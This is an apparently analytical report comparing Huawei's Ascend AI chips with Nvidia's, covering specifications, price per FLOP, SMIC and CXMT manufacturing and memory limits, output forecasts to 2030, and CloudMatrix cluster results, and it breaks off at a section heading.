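Huawei's 950PR has the same logic dies as its 950DT but cheaper memory with less than half the bandwidth. Huawei's Eric Xu presented both chips and their full specifications in a 2025 speech (Xu 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). The 950PR is for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt. The model can process all the words of a prompt together, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches, and slower memory holds it back less. The 950DT is for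 training and for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer and memory speed matters most. Epoch AI thinks Huawei split the product this way because it had too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for all its chips.

The chips on sale can fall short of these specifications. The Atlas 350, the first card with a 950PR, reaches 1.56 petaFLOPS on 4-bit numbers instead of 2 and has 112 GB of memory instead of 128 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026).

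### What a dollar buys

On 4-bit numbers the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT. The gap is only about fivefold on 8-bit numbers, because the B300 gains unusually much from the shorter format. Epoch AI also compared the two chips by price, assuming $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT:

B300: 13,500 teraFLOPS ÷ $40,000 ≈ 0.34 teraFLOPS per dollar

950DT: 2,000 teraFLOPS ÷ $20,000 = 0.10 teraFLOPS per dollar

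Nvidia's B300 would then do 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. It would have no advantage in memory bandwidth per dollar, since it has twice the bandwidth at twice the price.

Huawei's prices have since risen. Reuters reported in September that the 950DT cost more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), because Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market. *Huawei-Aktie*, an article on the German financial site finanzen.net, puts the increase at about 60% in three months, so Epoch AI's figure of $20,000 was close to the price at the start of the summer. At the new price, the B300 offers about 6.3 times as much arithmetic and 1.9 times as much bandwidth per dollar as the 950DT.

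Memory seems to account for most of the 950DT's price. The 950PR has the same logic dies but slower memory, and it costs about 80,000 yuan, which is 170,000 yuan less than the 950DT.

Huawei's chips are poor value by world standards, but a Chinese company can't legally buy a B300 at the American price. The smuggled servers on offer in November for almost $3 million would work out at about $370,000 per chip if each held the usual eight. For a company whose alternative is the black market, a 950DT is good value, with about one and a half times as much arithmetic per dollar as a smuggled B300 and five times as much bandwidth.

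### Huawei's next chips

Huawei plans to release a new generation of its Ascend AI chips every year, each with roughly twice the computing power of the last. In September 2026 it brought the release of the Ascend 960DT forward from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year and added the Ascend 980 to its plans, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

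| Chip | Planned launch | Speed on 4-bit numbers | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 4 petaFLOPS | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 8 petaFLOPS | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 8 petaFLOPS | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | about 16 petaFLOPS, if speed doubles again | unknown |

The specifications of the two 960 chips come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Huawei had planned for the 960 to reach 4 petaFLOPS at 4-bit work, and the PR version is twice as fast. Its 8-bit speed, which matters more for training, hasn't changed.

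Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Nvidia's B200 arrived in late 2024. The first Huawei Ascend chip to come close to its peak speed on 8-bit numbers is the 970, which was originally due in late 2028. On 4-bit numbers, the 960PR should be as fast as the 970, which would cut the lag to a little under three years. In memory bandwidth, the lag would be a little over two years, since the 960DT would exceed the B200's 8 TB per second in early 2027.

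Nvidia's lead in speed was set to grow from almost sevenfold to 17.5-fold as it moved from the B300 to Rubin. The earlier launch of Huawei's 960DT would cut that lead to about ninefold within months. But an earlier launch doesn't guarantee that customers will get many chips, and Huawei admits that it can't meet demand for the chips it already makes.

Better transistors will provide little of Huawei's planned improvement. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same process as the 950, and the 970 on a process that fits only about 20% more transistors in the same area. Yet the 970 is supposed to be four times as fast as the 950. Huawei would have to get most of the increase from larger dies or more dies in each package, both of which raise the risk that a defect ruins an expensive product. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, and it can use TSMC's denser processes. Nvidia can also face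 delays, and some of its most powerful Rubin systems were recently reported to have been pushed back to 2028.

### Other Chinese chips

Huawei is ByteDance's largest Chinese supplier of AI chips, followed by Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX, according to Reuters. Cambricon's flagship, the 590, has about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, according to McGuire. That is about a quarter of the H100's performance. Cambricon has been quoting prices for a successor, provisionally called the 690, but had not formally launched it by September. Moore Threads and MetaX also sell AI chips, and Alibaba and Baidu have designed their own.

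In 2022 Biren, one of these smaller firms, announced the BR100, which on paper was briefly faster than any Nvidia chip. Its 16-bit speed was 1.02 petaFLOPS, slightly more than the H100's. Biren was relying on TSMC to make the chip, but export controls stopped this before it was produced in large quantities (Epoch AI). Chinese engineers could evidently design a competitive chip by then, but they needed a foundry that could make it.

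The smaller firms add to China's supply, but a developer can't easily combine their chips with Huawei's in one training run because the chips use different software, connections and number formats. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, suggests that the smaller firms' chips are more useful for inference and separate experiments, which would free large groups of Huawei's Ascend chips for training.

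### Why software matters

Developers usually write models in a general framework such as PyTorch. Other software then has to turn each operation into instructions for a particular chip, select what to keep in that chip's memory, divide the work among thousands of chips and schedule the exchange of data so that the chips spend little time waiting. Nvidia's software for this is CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent is CANN.

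The quality of this software can matter as much as the chip. Epoch AI cites tests of the same Nvidia system with two programs for running models. Each chip produced 1,920 tokens per second with one program and 9,228 with the other, almost five times as many.

CUDA is about twelve years older than CANN and has far more users, documentation and ready-made code. Developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's performance, although it has 76% of the H100's speed on paper. Some of the shortfall could come from the chip itself, since the tests measured hardware and software together.

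Older Ascend chips also require a different style of programming from Nvidia's. They apply one instruction to a whole block of data, which is efficient but makes it hard to transfer code written for Nvidia's chips. The 950 can also split work into many small threads, as CUDA does. Huawei gave up some of the chip's limited silicon for this, which suggests it takes the problem seriously. Tom's Hardware says the new design may have slowed adoption, because customers have to rework a lot of their software.

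Chinese developers could help improve CANN by using it. Leading AI companies push Nvidia's chips hard enough to expose faults and bottlenecks, which Nvidia can then fix in its software or its next design. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei. A shortage of chips gives them a reason to get the most out of each one, and they tend to be more open about their models' designs than American companies. Xu promised to make most of CANN open-source by the end of 2025, which would let customers find and fix faults themselves. Huawei has also sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help move their code from CUDA.

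This process has only just begun, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. The most demanding users, whose feedback Huawei needs most, may therefore be the last to run their hardest work on Ascend chips.

### Running models

The evidence for Huawei's Ascend chips is strongest in inference. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR after customer tests went well, according to two insiders cited in RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026). By June, DeepSeek's V4 model was running on Ascend 950 systems, according to TrendForce (2026). DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models.

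In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered questions from potential investors, and a transcript leaked online. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to roughly 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Bloomberg later reported that Liang was frustrated that the discussions had become public, so the transcript is probably broadly genuine, but this doesn't confirm every number in it.

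Cunningham tested the four-to-one claim with a model of how each chip performs on different kinds of work. The comparison is between the Ascend 950DT and the GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in large server racks:

| What the comparison covers | Ascends needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Raw arithmetic | about 5 |
| Inference | 2.9 to 3.3 |
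| Training large models | 8 to 10 |

So Liang's ratio is reasonable for inference, though it perhaps slightly understates the performance of Huawei's chips. Cunningham also estimates that 16,000 Ascends could process 11 trillion to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller version of V4. DeepSeek's paying customers need between 3 trillion and 10 trillion tokens a day, so these chips could probably serve them, although this leaves out demand from the free chatbot. If the chips ran only the larger version, their capacity would fall to between 3 trillion and 5 trillion tokens a day.

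In the same model, the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, while the 910C uses about three times as much. If Cunningham is right, running inference on the newer chip could almost eliminate the heavy extra electricity use seen at Huawei's Horinger site, which is full of older Ascends. However, this is an estimate from specifications, and large installations of the 950DT are too new for it to have been tested in practice.

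### Training models

Training is harder for Huawei because it depends more on arithmetic, where the Ascends are weakest, and because one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. Cunningham's ratio of eight to ten for training is well above the fivefold gap in raw speed, which implies that the Ascends achieve only about 50% to 60% as much of their rated speed as Nvidia's chips do.

DeepSeek reportedly ran into these problems when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. It could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia (Epoch AI). The attempt used Huawei's older chips, and nobody outside the two companies knows how much of the trouble came from the hardware and how much from Huawei's CANN software.

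The evidence about V4, which DeepSeek released as a preview in April 2026, is more favourable but vague. Reuters reported that Ascends had done some of the training but did not establish which part. The most expensive part is pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. In later reinforcement learning, the model spends most of its time producing possible answers, much the same work as inference. DeepSeek could have used Ascends for that and kept its Nvidia chips for pre-training, so V4 does not show that Huawei has solved the problem that stopped R2.

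Better evidence comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. It says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, without having to return to an earlier saved version after an error. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 48 billion parameters × 35 trillion tokens ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

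Meituan did not name the chips, but said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. This rules out the 910C and suggests they were Huawei's older 910B or something similar. Cunningham assumes that such chips would achieve 30% of their rated speed, as Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends, and would lose more time to failures. On those assumptions, 50,000 of them would have needed about 33 days.

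Meituan's account is plausible, but it leaves out how long the run took and how often chips failed. LongCat performs about as well as smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The run is good evidence that Chinese chips can complete large-scale pre-training, but weak evidence that they can do so efficiently or produce a frontier model.

Cunningham estimates that pre-training a model like Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's July 2026 model, would take a little over twice as much computation as LongCat. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs could do that in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while the same number of GB300s might need five days. The final run may be a fifth or less of the total work, because developers first have to test designs and data on smaller models. The whole programme might therefore occupy 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends for much of a year.

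DeepSeek's planned data centre would have more chips than that, but the company intends to use them for inference. Huawei says training tests on the 950DT have produced "good results", and it expects many Chinese developers to start training models on it in 2027. Until one of them pre-trains a leading model on it, the main evidence for the claim is Huawei's own tests and Meituan's weaker model.

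## How many AI chips can China make?

Huawei is on course to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which together would provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's output. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production more than a shortage of logic dies. Huawei has reached this level by using up a stockpile of foreign HBM and putting slower memory in half of its chips. With only Chinese-made HBM, its output in 2028 would still be about 1% of Nvidia's.

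### Printing 7 nm-class chips without EUV

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses immersion DUV, which can print lines no closer than about 80 nm apart in a single exposure. But the finest wires in SMIC's newest process, N+3, are 32.5 nm apart.

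SMIC closes that gap by multiplying the lines it prints. It coats both sides of each temporary printed line with a thin film, then removes the line. This leaves two strips of film for every printed line, which halves the spacing. Repeating the steps halves it again. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined thin slices of a Huawei phone chip made on N+3. They infer that SMIC started with lines 128 nm apart and ended with transistor fins (the ridges of silicon that carry the current) 32 nm apart.

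N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an older process that does use EUV. But repeated patterning adds steps for every wafer, and each pattern has to line up with the ones beneath it. This takes machine time and creates more chances for a defect. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre. More layers would need quadruple patterning, so they expect the move to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the move to N+3 did.

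### How many dies work

Large dies suffer most from defects, as the simple yield formula, *e*<sup>−DA</sup>, shows. Epoch AI applies it to the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres, assuming that 70% of them work. An 800-square-millimetre die made in the same factory would do far worse:

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 cm² ≈ 0.26 defects per cm²

yield = *e*<sup>−0.26 × 8</sup> ≈ 12%

The Ascend 950 instead has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the same defect density, about 35% of these dies would work. If Huawei tests them before pairing them, it gets almost three times as many working chips from a wafer as it would with one 800-square-millimetre die.

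The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in September 2026 that SMIC's 7 nm yield was 26%, compared with 90% at TSMC, according to Live Trading News' *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. A yield is hard to interpret without a die size, which the article doesn't give. For a die the size of the Ascend 950's, 26% would imply 0.34 defects per square centimetre, not far from the 0.26 above. For a phone chip, it would imply almost one defect per square centimetre, a rate at which only about 2% of Ascend 950 dies would work. The 26% is therefore believable for AI chips but not for everything SMIC makes at 7 nm.

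The comparison with TSMC is harder to accept. If both yields are for dies of the same size, SMIC leaves about 13 times as many defects per unit of area. For 90% of its 400-square-millimetre dies to work, TSMC would need to average one defect per 38 square centimetres. TSMC's figure may be for smaller dies, or may include dies that work with some parts switched off.

Other reports of Huawei's yields vary widely. DIGITIMES cites reports from September 2024 of 50% for the Ascend 910B and 20% for the 910C. Another report that year gave only 20% for the 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* suggests that perhaps 20% of the chips were perfect and that Huawei could still sell many of the others as slower versions. TrendForce relays a Financial Times report that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had reached nearly 40% by February 2025, double the level a year earlier.

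A drop in yield from 40% to 26% would be odd, because yields usually improve with practice. But the 40% figure may partly reflect TSMC's work, since TSMC had made many of the dies in Huawei's earlier chips. SMIC has also moved to a harder manufacturing process since then.

Packaging causes further losses. Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports an estimate by the think tank CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survive packaging. Epoch AI assumes 80%. Each failure wastes two good logic dies and scarce memory.

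### Does SMIC have enough capacity?

Estimates of SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. In February 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put China's total at under 20,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, the bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 for all Chinese production at 28 nm and below, which implies considerably less at 7 nm.

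Huawei's AI chips need only a modest number of wafers. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35% of them work and 80% of the packages survive, the number of finished chips per wafer is:

143 × 35% ÷ 2 × 80% ≈ 20

At that rate, making 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year would take about 6,000 wafers a month, or about 8,400 with a die yield of 26%. Even Nikkei's estimate is high enough to allow for that.

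But Huawei also needs wafers for the tens of millions of phones it sells each year. Making 40 million Kirin chips a year, for illustration, would take about 10,000 wafers a month. Phone chips and Ascends together would nearly fill SMIC's most advanced lines if Nikkei is right, but would leave plenty of spare capacity if Patel and colleagues are right. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, take the more pessimistic view and consider capacity a more immediate problem than China's ability to design chips.

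SMIC's accounts don't settle how many AI chips China can make. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said it couldn't fully meet demand. But Zhao attributed most of the increase to products such as power-management chips, which don't need a 7 nm process. In the third quarter, the AI-related chips that sold better than expected were also mainly power, memory and controller chips, as Ma reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026).

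Until recently Huawei could avoid the problem, because it had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through a shell company, in breach of US export controls. Each 910C chip contains two dies, so that was enough for about 1.45 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected the supply to run out by mid-2026, after which SMIC would have to make nearly all the dies.

Chinese chipmakers are aiming for 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). They are starting from under 20,000, so they would have to roughly double their capacity every year. Zhao said around the same time that SMIC had bought some key machines but lacked the supporting equipment to complete production lines.

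Goldman Sachs expects slower growth, with Chinese supply of wafers at 7 nm and below rising 46% a year until 2035, according to Caixin's *China’s Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026). Observatorio Global's *China’s advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* reports that the bank expects demand to grow 17% a year, and that China can meet only 8% of demand at the start of the forecast. At those rates, Chinese foundries would meet about a quarter of demand in 2030 and nearly three-quarters in 2035.

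SMIC may not remain the only supplier. According to Ahmad and Wagner, it is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, at the government's direction. Huawei is also building its own factories and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024.

### Why memory is the tighter limit

HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory (DRAM) because the manufacturer must stack eight or more thin DRAM dies and join them with tiny vertical connections, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, gets a yield of 20% to 30% on HBM3E, its most advanced type, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. If a stack has eight layers that fail independently, a 70% yield means getting each layer right 96% of the time, and a 25% yield means 84%.

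Chinese companies stockpiled foreign HBM before the American ban took effect. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. About 7 million arrived in the month between the announcement of the controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the last of it to go into chips made in 2026.

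China's government also appears to see memory as the main problem. In trade talks in 2025, it asked the United States to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on access to TSMC or lithography machines.

CXMT has plenty of capacity for ordinary memory. It runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned factories could take the total past 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Very little of its current capacity goes to HBM. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expects 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

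The company also has a financial reason to hold back on HBM. Its gross margin on its main business was almost 85% in the first half of 2026 because of a worldwide memory shortage. Every wafer it moves from ordinary DRAM to HBM reduces its profits, because most of the HBM it makes fails. The prospectus for its July stock-market listing included no HBM project, although the company is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai worth at least $2.5 billion.

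CXMT's HBM3E won't help China make many more AI chips in 2026. The company was making small trial quantities by September, and Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing them for products that could go on sale in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Reuters reports that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. CXMT's smaller rival XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed that it is producing anything.

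### How Epoch AI arrives at 1.5 million

Because memory is the main limit, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
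| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

An Ascend 950 does about half as much arithmetic as an H100 and a 910C about three-quarters as much, so the total compute is roughly:

1,070,000 × 0.51 + 430,000 × 0.76 ≈ 870,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own figure for Huawei, calculated from unrounded specifications, is 880,000, just under 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Across the full range of estimates, Huawei's share is at most 6%.

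The total of 1.5 million has some outside support. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship that many, and the research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in the first half of the year, according to Global Times. Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 more in the second half to reach the total. That would be a large increase, but the first-half count predates the 950DT, which was due in the fourth quarter.

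The breakdown is much less certain than the total. Two Samsung distributors had unusually high revenue, and Epoch AI estimated smuggling by assuming that the excess came from illicit HBM and dividing that excess by a price of $15 per gigabyte. If smugglers charged more, the same revenue would correspond to less memory. Epoch AI calls this part of the model highly speculative.

The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM also looks optimistic. Tom's Hardware found in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. It also describes the memory on Huawei's 950PR card as HBM, whereas Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the memory in phones. If Tom's Hardware is right about the card, half of Huawei's production depends on an unidentified supply of HBM.

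### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

| Case | Year | Huawei's output | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources of memory | 2026 | 880,000 H100e | just under 4% |
| Chinese HBM only | 2026 | about 120,000 H100e | about 0.5% |
| Chinese HBM only | 2028 | about 1 million H100e | about 1% |
| Chinese HBM plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | 2028 | about 11 million H100e | about 11% |
| Very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 2030 | 12 to 18 million H100e | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

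If Huawei can use only Chinese HBM, it makes little more compute in 2028 than it does from all sources in 2026. CXMT's growth mostly makes up for the lost stockpile and the slower memory. Meanwhile, Nvidia's output rises to almost 100 million H100e.

Memory accounts for less of the gap between Nvidia and Huawei in 2028 than in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, which together give it nearly 200 times as much compute. For 2028, the estimates are 11 times as much memory and nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so the gap is still about 100-fold. Faster expansion at CXMT would therefore help Huawei less than it seems, unless Huawei's chips also improved.

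These results depend most on how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM and how many good stacks it gets from them. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches SemiAnalysis's wafer numbers only at the end of each year, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Without these two assumptions, the 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM would be almost a million instead of 240,000. Both are reasonable, since CXMT can't use December's capacity in January, but a ramp-up that came six months early would raise the estimate a lot. Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM matters less. In the model, it falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other designers grow.

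The forecast for 2030 is a rough calculation. It assumes that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and uses 30% of them for HBM. It also assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose specifications Epoch AI had to guess. The comparison also favors Huawei because it uses Nvidia's output for 2028, and Nvidia will probably make more in 2030.

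Even in an extreme scenario where Huawei smuggled in over $40 billion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only a ninth of Nvidia's output.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make 805,000 chips that year, but only about 300,000 in 2026 if it got no more foreign HBM. They thought CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. That is close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. Their forecast went wrong mainly because they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei designed the 950PR around such memory, and that chip now makes up half of the company's expected output.

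McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, made two forecasts for 2026, a main one of 1 million chips and an aggressive one of 2 million. The current estimate is halfway between them. McGuire's aggressive figure for 2025, 800,000, is what Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made. The US Commerce Department had said 200,000. (McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis as predicting 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but that was close to its forecast for 2026.)

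Several forecasters underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. Their forecasts of its share of compute were more accurate, because Nvidia's chips improved quickly. McGuire's aggressive case put Huawei's compute output at about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even with Huawei's production doubling to 4 million chips.

### Why TrendForce counts 5 million

The research firm TrendForce expects China's shipments of high-end AI chips to reach 5 million in 2026, up 83% in a year, according to Global Times. That is more than three times Huawei's expected output, most likely because TrendForce counts chips from every supplier, including foreign ones. IDC found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in China in the first half of 2026 and had 34% of the market, which implies total sales of about 2 million in six months. With some growth in the second half, 5 million would be a plausible total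 for the year.

TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026. If that applies to the 5 million, Chinese companies would supply about 4.5 million. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts only 2.1 million from all Chinese vendors, more than half of them from Huawei. The firms must define "high-end" differently, and TrendForce may be including many smaller inference chips. TrendForce has also raised its forecast a lot since December 2025, when large sales of Nvidia's H200 seemed likely and it expected domestic chips to take only 50% of the market in 2026 (TrendForce, 2025).

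Even 4.5 million Chinese chips would not change the comparison with Nvidia much. If 1.5 million came from Huawei and the other 3 million had about a quarter of the H100's performance, like Cambricon's 590, together they would provide about 1.6 million H100e, or 7% of Nvidia's output. Using DIGITIMES's total instead, the share would be 4% to 5%.

### What would make the forecasts too low?

Other Chinese designers need the same memory and wafers as Huawei, which limits how much they would add to China's output. In Epoch AI's model for 2028, Huawei gets about two-thirds of all Chinese HBM. If the rest went into chips that used it equally well, China's total would be about 1.5 million H100e instead of 1 million.

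Chips with cheaper, slower memory could add a similar amount. The 2028 forecast leaves out such chips, like the 950PR, because Huawei's published plans at the time included no successor with slower memory. Huawei has since announced the 960PR, which has a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth. Making 750,000 of those in 2028, at about one H100e each, would add another 750,000 H100e. Huawei would also need more logic dies, and SMIC's capacity could then become the limit.

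Better yields could have a larger effect. CXMT would get almost three times as much HBM3E from each wafer if it matched SK Hynix, though the forecast already includes some improvement. For logic chips, halving the number of defects would raise the yield of a 400-square-millimetre die from 35% to 59%. That would save wafers, but China couldn't make more AI chips while memory was short.

CXMT could also shift more of its existing capacity to HBM. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that HBM will get about 20% of CXMT's wafers in 2028, and doubling that share to 40% would double the number of stacks. Patel and colleagues think China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers, once the company has the tools to convert its lines. Beijing has already directed SMIC to share its best processes with a competitor, so it could plausibly press CXMT to give up some profit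 to make more HBM.

If China had twice as many wafers and also made 750,000 chips with cheaper memory, Huawei and the other Chinese designers would together produce nearly 4 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2028. That is four times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei using only Chinese HBM, but only about 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce.

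## Can bigger clusters and stacked chips make up for older manufacturing?

Bigger clusters already make up for some of the weakness of Huawei's chips, especially for running models rather than training them. Stacking could help more, but Huawei doesn't expect to have a stacked AI chip until about 2030. Both methods use extra silicon to compensate for older transistors, so neither relieves Huawei's shortage of chips.

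### CloudMatrix 384

Chips that share a large model constantly exchange results, so designers connect them in groups, called scale-up domains, over a very fast network and link the groups through a slower one. Nvidia's current domain is the NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips. Epoch AI says that each Blackwell chip can send 900 gigabytes (GB) per second to the others, even when all 72 send at once. Outside the rack, the speed drops to 100 GB per second. According to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), signals in copper cables deteriorate beyond about a metre, which makes it hard for Nvidia to spread the domain over more racks.

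Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical links to join 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that twelve racks hold the chips, eight to a server, and four hold network switches. The switches can handle every chip sending at full speed at once, as in Nvidia's rack. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server. Each chip's full speed is about 400 GB per second, less than half of Blackwell's, but CloudMatrix joins more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's rack.

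Liao, in *Huawei’s Interconnect Bet*, compares the system with Nvidia's rack of the same period, using figures from SemiAnalysis and Tom's Hardware:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 300 petaFLOPS | 180 petaFLOPS | 1.7 |
| Memory | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |

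Huawei's system therefore needs about 2.3 times as much power for the same arithmetic, close to the ratio of 2.5 that Rhodium Group cites. The gap is smaller for work that depends on memory, where the system needs 1.8 times as much power for the same bandwidth and hardly any more for the same capacity. China can afford the electricity, as the figures for Horinger showed. Using five chips for each of Nvidia's is harder, because Huawei can't make enough of them.

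### Results with DeepSeek's R1

CloudMatrix suits mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's R1, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. R1 has 256 experts in a layer and picks eight for each token, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. To generate answers, DeepSeek spread the experts over 144 Nvidia H800s, with two on each chip plus one that every token uses. Zuo and colleagues used 320 dies (160 chips), with one expert on each die. This way, no expert is delayed by another on the same die, and the model can use the memory bandwidth of many chips at once.

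Spreading out the experts means more messages, because each token has to travel to its experts and back. But according to Huawei, as cited by Epoch AI, 96% of these messages are only two bytes, so how quickly a chip can send and receive messages matters more than how much data a link can carry.

In Huawei's tests, each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second while giving every user a new token at least every 50 milliseconds. DeepSeek's H800s averaged 1,850. When reading prompts, Huawei's chips processed 6,688 tokens per second, compared with 4,026 for the H800, excluding text already in DeepSeek's cache. Giving users faster replies reduced each Huawei chip's output, which fell to 538 tokens per second when the limit was 15 milliseconds per token.

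These results are good evidence that the network works, since slow links would have left the chips idle, but weaker evidence that Huawei has caught up. Huawei staff and a partner company ran the tests and compared the results with published figures for the H100 and H800, not for Blackwell, the generation that CloudMatrix competes with. DeepSeek's numbers also come from its own deployment, while Huawei could choose the length of its test prompts.

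Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 of its AI computing systems to over 370 customers, according to Mint. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives the same total for systems built from the 910C. At 384 chips each, these systems would contain at least 384,000 chips, almost half of Huawei's estimated output for 2025.

### Why 8,192 chips are not comparable with 72

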